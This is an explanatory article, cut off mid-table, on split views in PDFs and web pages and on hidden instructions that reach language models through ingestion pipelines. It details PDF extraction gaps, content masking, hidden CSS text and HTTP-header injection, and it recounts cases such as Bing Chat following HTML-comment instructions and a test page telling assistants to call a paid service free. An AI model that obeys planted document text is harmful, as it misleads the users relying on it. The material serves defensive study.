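# Documents that show people one text and machines another, and hidden instructions to language models

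## How a document reaches a language model

A digital document is a file of bytes. A browser, word processor or PDF viewer turns those bytes into a page that people can read on a screen, which is called rendering. Other software recovers the words in the file as a string of characters, often without drawing the page, which is called text extraction. Search boxes, screen readers and the copy command depend on text extraction, and so do language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people now use to read contracts, CVs, research papers and web pages.

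Rendering and text extraction usually produce the same words, but they are separate processes and their results can differ. When the results differ in meaning, the document has a split view, in which a person sees one thing and a machine receives another. Some split views are accidental, while others come from hidden text, which reaches the machine but is not seen by a person looking at the document. Hidden text that tells a language model to do something is a hidden instruction. All of this material reaches the model through the ingestion pipeline, the series of steps that turns a file or web page into the model's input.

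### An uploaded file

Suppose a clerk receives a three-page invoice as a PDF, opens it, finds nothing odd and uploads it to an assistant with a request to list the amounts due. The assistant's servers now hold an exact copy of the file. How the service processes it depends first on the file type. For a PDF, the service can extract the text with a parser (software that reads a file's internal structure). Or it can draw each page as an image, then either pass the image to the model or run optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text from it.

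Many services combine these routes. According to Anthropic's *PDF support* documentation, the company's system converts every page into an image, extracts its text, and gives the model both. OpenAI's *File inputs* guide describes the same process for PDFs. OpenAI's interface takes only the text from Word and PowerPoint documents, leaving out embedded pictures and charts. For spreadsheets, it takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-generated summary, so the input includes sentences that are not in the file.

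Page images are expensive to process, so companies have a reason to leave them out. Models process text in tokens, typically words or parts of words, and companies charge by the token. One interface on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock extracts only the text of a PDF unless the developer turns on citations. Anthropic estimates that a three-page PDF takes about 1,000 tokens this way, compared with about 7,000 when page images are included.

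A document's length can also change what the model receives. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* help page, the model in the Claude app gets both text and visual content from documents of up to 100 pages, but only text from those of 101 to 1,000 pages. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found evidence of a similar switch in the web version of Google's Gemini 3. They built PDFs with 25 kinds of mismatch between the rendered page and the extracted text, then checked whether the machine-only text appeared in Gemini's answers. It never appeared with files of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but when they padded the files to 120 pages with harmless filler, it appeared for 21 of the 25 mismatches. Liu and Ming could not inspect Google's servers, so they inferred the change from page images to extracted text, and they guess that the motive was cost. Users were not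 notified of any change.

A document's text may be too long for the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes one solution, with a warning that the details may change. ChatGPT Enterprise puts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly into the context window, starting from the beginning of the document. Any text beyond that goes only into a private search index, from which the software fetches passages that seem relevant to the question.

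To build an index of this kind, software divides the text into chunks. By default, OpenAI's *Retrieval* service for developers uses chunks of 800 tokens, each repeating the last 400 tokens of the one before. A search returns at most ten chunks unless the developer asks for more. With these settings, a report of 100,000 tokens becomes roughly 250 chunks, and one search returns at most 8,000 tokens, or 8 per cent of the report. The chunks returned depend on the question, so a hidden sentence on page 90 could reach the model when a user asks about delivery dates but not when the same user asks about prices.

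In the last step, the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the document's text into one sequence, which is the model's input. In OpenAI's published Harmony format, each message carries a role label, and a program renders the labelled messages into a single format and converts them into tokens.

After uploading the invoice, the clerk sees nothing of the process until the model's answer appears. Liu and Ming note that services do not ordinarily display the extracted text beside the page. Few users would know whether their model received page images, the full text or ten chunks. The invoice on the clerk's screen is one program's rendering, so reading it before upload checks only the rendered page, which the model may never receive.

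### A fetched web page

A web page takes a shorter path to the model, but one with more places where the text a person sees can differ from the text the model reads. When a person opens an address, the browser downloads the page's HTML (the code that marks up its text), applies style rules that set colours, sizes and positions, and runs scripts (small programs that may load or rewrite much of the content).

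A language model's fetching tool can skip most of that. With Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the model requests an address, Anthropic's servers retrieve the text there, and the text goes into the model's context. If the address leads to a PDF, the servers extract its text automatically. The tool does not support pages that scripts build in the browser, so if a shop's prices load by script, the model may not receive prices that a customer can see. The tool may also return a cached copy of a page that is older than the version a person sees.

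Anthropic estimates that fetching an average 10-kilobyte web page uses about 2,500 tokens, and a 500-kilobyte research paper about 125,000. Developers can set a limit beyond which the tool cuts off the text. In the newer version, the model can also write and run code that filters the page before any of it enters the context window. A developer who calls the tool directly can read the retrieved text in the response, but someone using a finished chat product sees only what the product displays, which may be only a link.

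### Why documents carry text that nobody sees

Files contain more than their visible words because some readers cannot use the visible page and because software needs information that the page has no room for.

A screen reader speaks the text of a page aloud for blind people, but it can't read out a photograph or a chart. Authors therefore attach alternative text, a written description that the browser doesn't normally display. For the same reason, a button that shows only a magnifying glass can have the hidden label "Search". A scanned letter is an image, so scanning software often uses optical character recognition (OCR) to identify the words and places them in an invisible layer behind the image, where people can search and copy them. Files also contain metadata, such as a title, an author's name and a date, which helps people sort and find them.

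In PDF these functions are part of the design. Liu and Ming point out that the format is older than any language model, and that its separate paths for rendering and extraction serve accessibility, search and copying. The standard simply does not require the two paths to give matching results, because no one then needed the guarantee. (The next section takes up how a PDF can display one text and yield another.)

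Undisplayed text does not prove deceit, and a filter that deleted all of it would remove the descriptions that blind readers rely on. Innocent undisplayed text can also be wrong. If OCR misreads a faded 7 on a bill as a 1, the image shows 7,200 but the text layer behind it contains 1,200, and a model that receives only the text layer will report the smaller sum.

People exploited the difference between what readers see and what machines read long before language models. In the early 2000s, site owners typed lists of popular search terms in white on a white background. Visitors saw a blank strip, but search engines indexed every word. The trade publication Search Engine Journal treats today's hidden instructions as a revival of that trick. The old version raised a page's position in the search results, and the user still had to open the page and judge it. With a language model, the hidden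 words may change the description the user gets of the page or of the person who wrote it.

### Three ways to get different content

White-on-white text depends on two programs reading the same file differently. Everyone gets the same bytes, so anyone who has the file can, in principle, render it, extract its text and compare the results.

A single web address can also offer several formats. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange pages, allows this through content negotiation, in which the client lists the formats it prefers and the server chooses one. A browser might receive HTML while an AI tool receives Markdown, a plainer text format, as two representations of the same resource. The bytes differ openly, and a person can request the other representation to see what it contains. Whoever runs the server decides whether the two have the same meaning.

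Finally, a server can try to identify what kind of reader is requesting a page and send one kind materially different content, which is called cloaking. Browsers, crawlers and AI tools identify themselves with a name, the user agent, and the server can use this or other clues to tell them apart. Cloaking is much harder to notice than the other two methods because a person who visits the address gets only the version meant for people, and saving the page or inspecting its code will not reveal the other version.

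### Why a model can mistake a document for a command

Showing people one text and machines another matters more because language models can follow instructions in a document instead of just reporting them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) established this problem. Until then, researchers had mostly pictured prompt injection, the use of crafted text to override a model's instructions, as something a user typed into a chat. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which attackers place instructions in material that a model is likely to retrieve, such as a web page or an email, and wait for someone else's assistant to read it.

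One of their tests used Microsoft's Edge browser, whose sidebar let the assistant Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that browsers do not display. Bing Chat followed the instructions, and in most cases it kept following them for the rest of the conversation. It also accepted prompts hidden this way that its filters blocked when a user typed them. The researchers concluded that data and instructions were "not disentangled" in such systems. Their demonstrations, on a few systems from early 2023, show that the attack was possible but not how often it succeeded. A later section covers how often current models obey hidden instructions.

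The pipeline assembles a sequence of tokens, which Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell describe in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) as a single continuous stream. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Tags divide the stream into roles. A tag for tool output is supposed to mean that the model should use the text that follows but never obey it. But the tags are also tokens, and the model has to learn their meaning in training. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) notes that current models pass all their inputs through one shared embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and have no separate channel for text with higher authority.

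Older technologies faced a similar problem and solved it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could whistle a command to the switch. In the 1980s a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Similarly, a developer using SQL, the language of database queries, can send the command and the customer's data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command.

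David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the fix for SQL injection to work for prompt injection. A database handles commands and data by different operations. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, so it may never be possible to remove the vulnerability completely. A filter cannot separate commands from content by vocabulary either, because both are written in ordinary language. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared collections of developers' instructions with 50,000 user messages and found that 61.5 to 82.3 per cent of the instruction vocabulary also occurred in the messages, depending on how the text was split into tokens.

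Training can still teach a model to respect a boundary between instructions and data. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) wrapped every instruction and piece of data in labelled blocks, using markers that ordinary text cannot imitate. They then trained two small models to carry out only the instruction named by a separate pointer. On a benchmark with instructions planted in ordinary text tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 96.3 to 0.02 per cent for the larger model. Where the instructions arrived in a tool's output, the share fell from 52.8 to 3.1 per cent. These results are strong evidence that training can help, though both benchmarks consist of known attacks. The boundary is still learned and sometimes fails, whereas a database can guarantee that it never treats data as instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack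 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters and role labels in general as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

### A false claim is not an instruction

The clerk's invoice could hide either a false claim or an instruction. In the first case, the page on the screen shows a total of €1,200, but the extracted text gives €12,000. The model does what the clerk asked and lists the amount in the document it received, €12,000. In the second case, the page and the extracted text both give €1,200, but the extracted text also contains a sentence telling the assistant to mark the invoice as approved.

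The two cases call for different protection. A model that has learned to ignore every command in a document would leave the second invoice unapproved but still get the first one wrong, because a false total is not a command. Liu and Ming focus on this kind of error, planting only claims in their study, and give a definition that covers it. Let V(D) be the claims that a person can see in document D, and Xₑ(D) the claims that reach the machine through an extractor e. The extraction is sound if Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that is missing from V(D) or contradicts it. It is complete if it includes every claim in V(D) whose absence would change the result of the task. The extraction of the €12,000 invoice is not sound. An extraction that lost the line "less 10 per cent discount" would be incomplete, even if the document had no hidden text.

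Indirect prompt injection does not require hidden text, since a model may follow an instruction that any visitor could read. Much hidden text also contains no explicit instructions. Search Engine Journal reports on a study of 196,682 CVs by Mohan Zhang and co-authors, who found what they class as hidden prompt injections in about 1 per cent. More than 90 per cent of those contained blocks of keywords instead of explicit instructions, much like the keywords that site owners once typed in white for search engines.

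## PDF files that display one text and yield another

An invoice can show a reader €1,200 and yield €12,000 to software because a PDF stores instructions for drawing a page separately from information about what the drawing means, which may be missing. Adobe developed the format in the 1990s to make documents look the same on every computer and printer. *Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)* (Allison, 2022), a NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory introduction for developers, traces it to PostScript, a language for driving laser printers. A printer needs the shape and position of each mark, but not the letter it represents. Adobe released the format to the International Organization for Standardization in 2007, and the resulting standard, ISO 32000, still emphasizes appearance.

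A PDF can contain words as an image, as lines and curves, or as electronic text. Recovering words from images and curves requires OCR. Even electronic text can be hard to recover, because a PDF may store it as codes for shapes in a font rather than as standard character codes.

### One code, two lookups

A PDF describes each page in a content stream, a list of commands that choose a font, set a position and show a string of character codes, which are just numbers. To display the page, software looks up each code in the font and draws the corresponding shape, called a glyph. To extract the text, software looks up the same code elsewhere to find a Unicode value, the number that a worldwide standard assigns to each letter, digit and symbol.

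Allison shows both lookups in a PDF made by typing "Hello World!" in Microsoft Word. The content stream represents the H with an exclamation mark, whose code is 21 in hexadecimal (base 16). The font embedded in the file has the drawing of an H at that number, and a separate table, the ToUnicode map, pairs 21 with 48, the Unicode value of H. Nothing about the file is suspicious, but the H on the page comes from the font and the H in the extracted text comes from the ToUnicode map.

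Not every font comes with such a map, so software needs alternatives. *Extraction of Text Content*, a clause of the 2008 standard, lists them in order of priority:

1. If the font has a ToUnicode map, use it.
2. If a simple font uses a standard encoding or standard glyph names, turn the code into a name, such as "eacute", and look up the name in a list published by Adobe.
3. If a composite font (a kind that can hold thousands of characters, as Chinese and Japanese need) uses a known character collection, turn the code into a character's number in that collection and look up its Unicode value.

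If all of these fail, then according to the standard there is no way to determine what the code represents, and the software may choose a character. Liu and Ming write that software usually treats the raw code as a Unicode value. For Allison's H, that would give an exclamation mark.

The ToUnicode map is optional even in PDF 2.0, according to a list of corrections to that version from the PDF Association, the format's industry body. The map can also produce several characters from a single code, which is useful because many fonts draw the letters f and i as a single joined glyph. Kirkpatrick, an Adobe employee, explained in a 2016 message to a web standards mailing list that the map can turn that glyph back into two characters. The standard allows up to 512 bytes of output per code, enough for a couple of sentences, and the lookup does not depend on what the glyph looks like.

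### Overridden meaning

Liu and Ming sort their 25 mismatches, which they call extraction gaps, into four families. They tested every gap on 16 pieces of PDF software. Ten both draw pages and extract text, including Adobe Acrobat and PDFium, the PDF engine in Google's Chrome browser. The other six convert documents into text for other programs, including language-model applications.

Three of the gaps override the meaning of fully visible text. In one, the content stream contains the hexadecimal code 52, for which the font draws an R. A correct ToUnicode map pairs this code with 0052, the Unicode value of R. Liu and Ming changed that entry to 0041, the value of A. A PDF viewer still draws an R because it doesn't use the map for drawing, but an extractor that follows the map outputs an A. The change applies wherever the code occurs in that font, so a heading that reads RATE would be extracted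 as AATE. The change adds no text to the file, so a filter that searches for invisible words would not detect it.

The ToUnicode gap affected seven of the ten programs that draw and extract, and all six text converters.

The other two overrides use ActualText, an attribute that supplies replacement text for a stretch of the page. In Liu and Ming's example, the page shows SAFE and the attribute contains FRAUD, so a program outputs FRAUD if it applies ActualText and SAFE if it doesn't. To falsify the invoice's total, an author could attach "€12,000" to the visible "€1,200" without changing any font. ActualText can also replace text one character at a time. Liu and Ming count this as a separate gap because programs that handle whole phrases correctly sometimes apply only part of a character-by-character replacement.

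ActualText exists because the other information in the file is sometimes wrong or absent. *Replacement Text*, a section of Adobe's reference manual for PDF 1.7, gives as examples joined letters, decorated letters in an illuminated manuscript and large capitals at the start of a chapter, all of which may be drawings. The PDF Association's *Glossary of accessibility terminology in PDF* adds that ActualText can correct OCR errors. If OCR software misread a faded 7 as a 1, ActualText can supply the correct 7. Requiring ActualText to match the character codes beneath it would therefore defeat its purpose.

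PDFium used to ignore an ActualText entry if the current font had no mapping for any of the characters in it. When the developers removed this check, they considered in the accompanying note, *Current font need not contain part of ActualText*, whether the check had been meant to stop phishing, where copied text deliberately differs from what the page shows. They decided that a malicious author could easily get round it, while honest authors lost a feature they needed. That is a reasonable judgement for a browser, where someone who copies a sentence usually sees what they have pasted. It is riskier in an ingestion pipeline, where the extracted text goes to a model without anyone looking at it.

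Liu and Ming found the ActualText gaps in five of the ten programs that both display pages and extract text, but in none of the six converters. The converters avoided the gaps only because they do not apply ActualText, so they also lose the corrections and transcriptions that honest authors put in it.

### Text that leaves no mark on the page

Eleven gaps, the largest family, add text that the extractor picks up but the reader can't see. Two of them use the text rendering mode, a setting that controls how software paints glyphs. Mode 3 paints nothing, and scanning software uses it for the searchable text layer of a scanned page. Mode 7 turns the outlines of the letters into a stencil, so whatever the file draws next appears only inside them. If the file draws nothing there, the letters stay invisible.

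Software still has to lay out this text as if it were visible. The PDF Association's corrections require the writing position to advance after each glyph in modes 3 and 7 exactly as in the other modes. Invisible words therefore have normal positions and spacing, and an extractor that reads the text commands without tracking the rendering mode would normally extract them like visible words.

The remaining nine gaps hide text that the software does paint, or would paint under other settings. The text may:

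- be white on a white background, or fully transparent
- have a font size near zero, a height of zero, or a width squeezed to almost nothing
- lie beyond the edge of the page, or outside the area where drawing is allowed
- lie underneath an opaque shape that the file draws later
- belong to a layer that is switched off, as an architect might switch off the wiring on a floor plan.

Programs check for some of these ways of hiding text and not others. All ten programs that both draw pages and extract text returned the transparent, tiny and squeezed text, and nine returned the white text. Only three returned text from beyond the page edge, and six returned text from a switched-off layer. Among the converters, PyPDF and PDFMiner, two open-source Python libraries, returned the hidden text in all eleven cases.

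The hidden text can be very short. In some of Liu and Ming's test documents, the page shows the review code LARK-27, followed on the same line by three invisible characters. An extractor that keeps them returns LARK-27XQ9. Someone reading the extracted text would see a plausible code with no stray sentence beside it.

Allison notes that authors also hide text by accident, and failed redaction is a familiar example. A black rectangle drawn over a name hides it on screen but leaves it in the content stream, where any extractor can read it. In *Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association, Wermelinger (2025), an engineer at the software company Pdf Tools, points out that the standard requires redaction software to remove all traces of the selected content. This is hard to do because the same words may remain in a bookmark, a comment, a page thumbnail or an ActualText entry.

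A PDF's embedded font can reveal part of a text that the author wanted to hide from everyone. To save space, many PDFs embed only the glyphs that the document uses. In Wermelinger's example, an editor removes the name from the sentence "His name was John". If the software deletes the word but doesn't change the font, the font still contains J, o and h, which the remaining words don't use.

### The order of the words

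A PDF can also yield the wrong text even when every word is visible and every character is correct. The standard allows a content stream to draw text in any order, and Allison explains that one command may show a word, half a word or several words. Some programs that write PDFs leave out the spaces and move the next word to the right instead. The extractor must then infer from the width of the letters whether a gap is a space, and it sometimes returns "helloworld" or "H ello world". Many extractors collect all the pieces of text on a page and sort them by position.

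Liu and Ming's two-column example contains only six items:

| Left column | Right column |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| C | D |
| E | F |

A person reading across the three rows of a two-column table gets A B C D E F. If the PDF's content stream draws the whole left column before the right one, an extractor that follows the stream returns A C E B D F. If the left column held "Deposit", "Balance" and "Fee", and the right column the three amounts, the output would be three labels followed by three numbers. A model might pair them correctly by counting, but if one amount were blank, the numbers after it would shift to the wrong labels.

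Reading down the columns would be correct for a magazine article, where the extractor that sorts by position would wrongly join each line of the left column to the line beside it. Allison lists this among the ordinary problems of text extraction. To choose the right order, software has to distinguish a table from an article, but the drawing commands do not record which one the page contains.

The author of a PDF may include a structure tree, which labels headings, paragraphs and table cells and puts them in a logical order. Screen readers benefit greatly from a good one. But W3C's *Techniques for WCAG 2.0*, accessibility guidance from the web's main standards body, explains that the tree is separate from the visible content and that its order can be entirely independent of where things appear on the page. Software that follows the tree therefore relies on information that the author supplied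 and the reader cannot see.

Six of the ten programs that draw pages and extract text got the two-column test wrong, as did two of the six converters. Five programs and three converters got the three-column test wrong. The remaining gap in this family, which scrambles a short sequence of items within a line, misled three of the ten programs and one converter. Wermelinger applies the idea to single letters. "Parrot" and "raptor" contain the same letters, so an author who positions each letter separately can store them in the order of one word and have the page display the other.

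### Fonts that leave the meaning open

Allison gives an example of an accidental failure, a 2002 conference paper on remote sensing whose PDF lacks usable Unicode mappings. The paper is readable on screen, but copying its introduction from Adobe's reader produces nonsense, as does extracting it with pdftotext, a common tool. An open-source OCR program, working only from the image of the page, recovers the text with a few errors. A search engine that relied on extraction could not have found the paper by its contents.

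Eight of Liu and Ming's gaps depend on what extractors do when this kind of information is missing or incomplete. Two concern Type 3 fonts, in which each glyph is a small set of drawing commands stored in the PDF. The font maps each code to a glyph name and each name to a drawing, and the author can choose both. The standard's example, in the PDF Association's corrected version, is a font that draws a filled square and a filled triangle for the codes that normally mean a and b.

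Liu and Ming's test font uses the codes 41, 42 and 43, which normally mean A, B and C. The codes map to glyphs named C_glyph, A_glyph and B_glyph, but these glyphs are drawn as A, B and C, so the page shows ABC. Without a ToUnicode map, an extractor that relies on the glyph names returns CAB. One that keeps the raw codes returns ABC, which matches the page only because the font happens to use the normal codes.

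The text extracted from this file also depends on which extractor is used, a choice few users know about. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building language-model applications, lets developers load PDFs with any of several extractors. Liu and Ming tested seven of LangChain's PDF loaders on the Type 3 file and on a file in which the suffix XQ9 has zero height.

| LangChain loader | Output when the page shows LARK-27 | Output when the page shows ABC |
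|---|---|---|
| PyPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | The three glyph names |
| PyMuPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | CAB |
| PyPDFium2 | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| PDFMiner | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| Docling | XQ9LARK-27 | The three glyph names |
| OpenDataLoader | LARK-27 | Nothing |
| Unstructured | LARK-27X | ABC |

OpenDataLoader removed the hidden suffix from one file and lost the visible text of the other. None of the seven returned the visible text of both files.

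The other six font gaps involve composite fonts with one piece of information removed, such as a field that identifies the type of font or the character collection. PDF viewers usually draw the page correctly without it. Extractors fall back on different assumptions, such as that the bytes of the text should be read in pairs instead of singly. The letters A and B have the codes 41 and 42, but the pair 4142 is the Unicode value of a Chinese character, so a line of English can come out as Chinese.

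An attacker has less control here than with ActualText, because the result depends on the extractor's assumptions. The composite-font gaps affected between two and five of the ten programs that both draw and extract text. Small details also mattered, since the three-letter Type 3 file misled two of the ten and a four-letter version misled nine.

### How the gaps were found and measured

Earlier research had mostly tested individual tricks. Liu and Ming searched systematically for differences in how programs handle PDFs, using the Arlington PDF Model, a set of tables listing every object that the PDF standard defines and the values each may take. They had a language model go through the tables and propose places where two programs might reasonably behave differently. The language model had to quote the table entry behind each proposal, and Liu and Ming treated the proposals only as hypotheses.

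Liu and Ming turned the hypotheses into 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF software. In 154 groups, at least two programs produced different results for the drawn page or the extracted text. The extracted text differed in 72 of those groups. Many of the groups were variations on the same problem, so Liu and Ming merged those with the same cause and pattern of output. They kept a case only if the page looked stable, the extractor returned text that differed from it, and a single mechanism explained the difference. This left 25 gaps, 14 of which had no close counterpart in the earlier research they surveyed.

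The search relied on disagreement between programs, so it could have missed a construction that they all misread in the same way. Liu and Ming do not present the catalogue as complete.

For each gap, they then made a one-page PDF containing a unique marker and tested it on all 16 programs. For programs that also draw pages, they compared the extracted text with the program's own rendering, first using OCR and then inspecting every page by eye. Any mismatch was therefore between two parts of the same program. For the six converters, they checked whether the marker or another expected error appeared in the output.

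| Software that draws and extracts | Gaps exposed, of 25 | Software that converts to text | Gaps exposed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFium | 22 | PyPDF | 20 |
| MuPDF | 19 | Docling | 18 |
| PDF Expert | 19 | PDFMiner | 17 |
| PDFBox | 18 | Unstructured | 17 |
| Poppler | 17 | OpenDataLoader | 11 |
| Foxit | 16 | LlamaParse | 10 |
| PDF.js | 15 | | |
| Xpdf | 12 | | |
| Ghostscript | 11 | | |
| Adobe Acrobat | 9 | | |

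Every gap worked on at least one program, and every program exposed at least nine gaps. The counts are not safety ratings, because a program that crashed or returned nothing was not counted as exposing a gap. Acrobat failed to export text from several of the composite-font files, so its score of 9 does not mean that it handled the other 16 gaps correctly. The totals also give equal weight to a gap that lets an author insert whole paragraphs and one that garbles three letters.

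These figures also do not show how often such files occur, because Liu and Ming made the test files themselves. They checked that the method was not limited to artificial one-page files by inserting the three overrides and eleven kinds of hidden text into an existing PDF. Its first page looked the same as before, and at least one of the six converters recovered each marker.

Each program's mistakes were consistent enough to identify it. A four-page test file that combined a ToUnicode override, a three-column layout and two font problems produced a different set of answers from each of the 16 programs. Someone auditing a document service could use such a file to learn what kind of extractor the service uses. Liu and Ming caution that other software in a commercial service may clean up or divide the text, so the answers indicate a type of behaviour rather than an exact product.

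### PDF Mirage and earlier attacks

Markwood, Shen and colleagues demonstrated font-based split views in *PDF Mirage* (2017), years before people were uploading PDFs to chatbots. Their technique, which they called content masking, used fonts with rearranged glyphs, so that the code for one letter drew another, and left the ToUnicode map unaltered. The stored text and the visible text then differed, just as they do when the font is correct and the map is wrong.

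The researchers targeted services that extracted text and ignored the fonts. One type assigns papers to reviewers at academic conferences by comparing the distinctive words in each submission with those in the reviewers' own publications. The researchers rebuilt the system used by the networking conference INFOCOM, trained it on 2,094 papers by 114 members of a security conference's committee, and tested it on 100 other papers. They could steer a paper to a chosen reviewer by replacing enough of its stored keywords with that reviewer's keywords, while the page still displayed the original words. They also matched a single paper to three reviewers.

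A font can draw each character code in only one way, so masking a word can take several fonts. If the stored word is "banana" and the page should show "orange", the three a's must appear as r, n and e, which takes three fonts. Masking is also harder when the two words differ in length. To mask whole documents, Markwood and colleagues switched from fonts made for particular words to a set of about 84 fonts, one for each glyph they needed.

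They also tested masking against Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detection service, using ten published papers. A teacher would see a readable essay, while Turnitin would receive scrambled characters that matched nothing in its collection.

In their last experiment, the researchers replaced the stored text of five well-known papers with gibberish and submitted the files to four search engines. All four indexed the papers, but Google later removed them. Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo returned them for searches unrelated to the visible pages, although Yahoo's spam detection caught them at first. The researchers were concerned that advertising or illegal material could appear in results for innocent searches. The search engines could have avoided the problem by using OCR to read the rendered pages, but Markwood and colleagues note that they did not because of the processing it required.

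The technique still works. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) remapped glyphs using only features that the PDF standard allows, and most of the text-extracting AI systems they tested misread the result. They also found that the preprint server arXiv relied on a file's metadata and fonts to decide whether a PDF came from TeX, the typesetting system common in mathematics and physics. An author can change both without changing how the page looks.

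A digital signature does not establish which text is the true one. Liu and Ming cite three studies from 2019 to 2021 of attacks on signed PDFs. One covered forged approval signatures, another the hiding and replacement of content in signed files, and the third a kind of signature that certifies a document while permitting some later changes. Those attacks concern whether a signed document still shows what the signer approved, but a PDF's displayed and extracted text can differ before anyone signs. The signature can then cover a file whose page reads €1,200 and whose extracted text reads €12,000, and it remains valid because nobody has altered the file since.

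### A requirement that the standard lacks

Liu and Ming argue that these mismatches occur because ISO 32000 doesn't require a page and its extracted text to agree, not because of a bug in any single program. The standard's wording supports their argument. Software "can use" the listed methods to find a Unicode value, and may choose any character if those methods fail. Two extractors can therefore return different words from the same file while both follow the standard.

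The test results support the same conclusion. Independent teams wrote these programs, yet each has gaps, and the gaps depend on the program's general design. Tools that read text commands directly return most hidden text, while tools that apply accessibility features are vulnerable to false text in ActualText. Repairing one program would not fix the others, and a new program could follow the standard and still have the same problems.

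The argument is less convincing for composite fonts, because some of those files lack information that the standard requires. The PDF Association's corrections, for example, list the font descriptor as required in the type of font that Liu and Ming tested without one. Such a file is defective, and the split view arises because viewers open it anyway. A viewer could refuse to open such files, but its users would then lose access to many old and badly made documents. The scores also range from 9 gaps to 22, which shows that developers could improve their software considerably regardless of the standard.

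A rule that extracted text must equal visible text would not work, because it would forbid alternative text and OCR layers. A narrower rule, that every ToUnicode entry must match its glyph, would be hard to enforce. A font describes an R as a set of curves that don't identify the letter, so a program checking an entry would have to recognise the shape, which is a form of OCR.

Liu and Ming therefore argue that the ingestion pipeline should be responsible for deciding which differences between the page and the extracted text are legitimate, and for blocking the rest. This requires the original PDF. In *CrackedPDFs*, a study of hidden instructions in PDFs, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) observe that extraction can discard the positions, rendering modes and font details that reveal how text was hidden. If a filter receives LARK-27XQ9 as a plain string, it cannot distinguish the last three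 characters from the rest.

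## Text that web pages carry but do not show

Hiding text in a web page takes less skill than hiding it in a PDF, because anyone who can edit the HTML can hide a paragraph with one style rule. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) reports a test of what happens to such text when an AI system fetches the page. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections that listed an annual subscription at £52. The page also contained six instructions for AI assistants, including one to tell the user that the subscription was free.

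Visitors could not see five of the six instructions. One was in an HTML comment, one in a block hidden by a style rule, one in white text on a white background, one in an image's alternative text and one in a one-pixel element. The sixth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants. Text extraction dropped the comment and the alternative text. The other four instructions reached the model as ordinary page text, mixed in with the collection days.

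### How a browser decides what to paint

A browser first parses the HTML into a tree of elements, such as headings, paragraphs and images. The words between an element's tags become text nodes. Comments also become nodes, but the browser never displays them. An image's alternative text is an attribute, a value attached to the image's tag.

Next, the browser works out which style rules apply to each element. These rules, written in a language called CSS, may be in the tag itself, elsewhere in the page or in a separate file. The browser uses them to give each element a box with a size and a position. It then paints the boxes from back to front, so one box can cover another.

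A simple text extractor builds the tree, collects the text nodes and joins them without applying any styles. This is why Saxton's white text was extracted and the comment was not.

Text can become invisible at any point after the browser has built the tree. An element with the rule `display:none` gets no box, while one with `visibility:hidden` gets a box that stays empty. Other rules shrink the letters or their box to a pixel or less, cut away the part of the box that contains the words, or move the box far beyond the edge of the page. The browser paints text that matches its background or lies beneath another block, but a reader can't see it. In every case the words are still text nodes, so the extractor collects them.

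Some extractors skip an element if its tag contains `display:none`, but they can miss the same rule in a separate stylesheet. Detecting white text that is hidden by its background requires checking the colour behind it, which may come from another element or an image. Reliable detection therefore requires most of the processing a browser does to display a page. Deleting everything that styling hides would also remove useful content, such as menus that open on a click.

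Scripts can reverse the usual pattern by delivering hidden text only to systems that run a browser. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts on one page. One of its scripts waited until the page had loaded, then decoded an instruction and inserted it off-screen. A scanner that examined only the downloaded HTML would have found the encoded version, and a simple text extractor would probably have found nothing.

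### Comments, metadata and structured data

Plain-text extraction normally drops HTML comments, but a model that receives the HTML source gets them all, as Bing Chat did in Greshake and colleagues' 2023 test.

A page's metadata includes its title, a short description and the text that messaging apps show when someone shares a link. Most of it is in HTML attributes, so a simple text extractor keeps only the title. An instruction in the metadata can still reach a model, because other services that collect it for link previews may pass it to a model of their own.

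Structured data describes a page's contents, such as a product's name, price and rating, in a fixed format for search engines. It usually sits in a script element that the browser doesn't display. General text extractors tend to skip it, but a price-comparison service might read only that.

### HTTP headers

Before the HTML, a server sends headers, which are lines of technical information such as the format of the reply and how long a browser may store it. The server's operator can also add headers with other names and any text. ilsoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* explains that a browser does not act on a header named X-AI, but a tool that fetches pages may pass the entire reply to a model, headers included. Human Coders News' *Prompt injection via les en-têtes HTTP* (2026) notes that this depends on the tool. The headers appear neither on the page nor in its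 source code, but a visitor can inspect them with the browser's developer tools.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes four forms in which a model may receive a page. Plain text is what remains after removing the HTML tags. The HTML source keeps the tags, attributes, scripts and comments, and the full response adds the headers. A snapshot is a structured description of the rendered page, which the paper took from the browser-automation tool Playwright. The paper used these forms in 5,200 trials, which a later section describes. The table shows what each form typically contains, though individual tools differ.

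| Where the text is | Plain text | HTML source | Full response | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element with `display:none` | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
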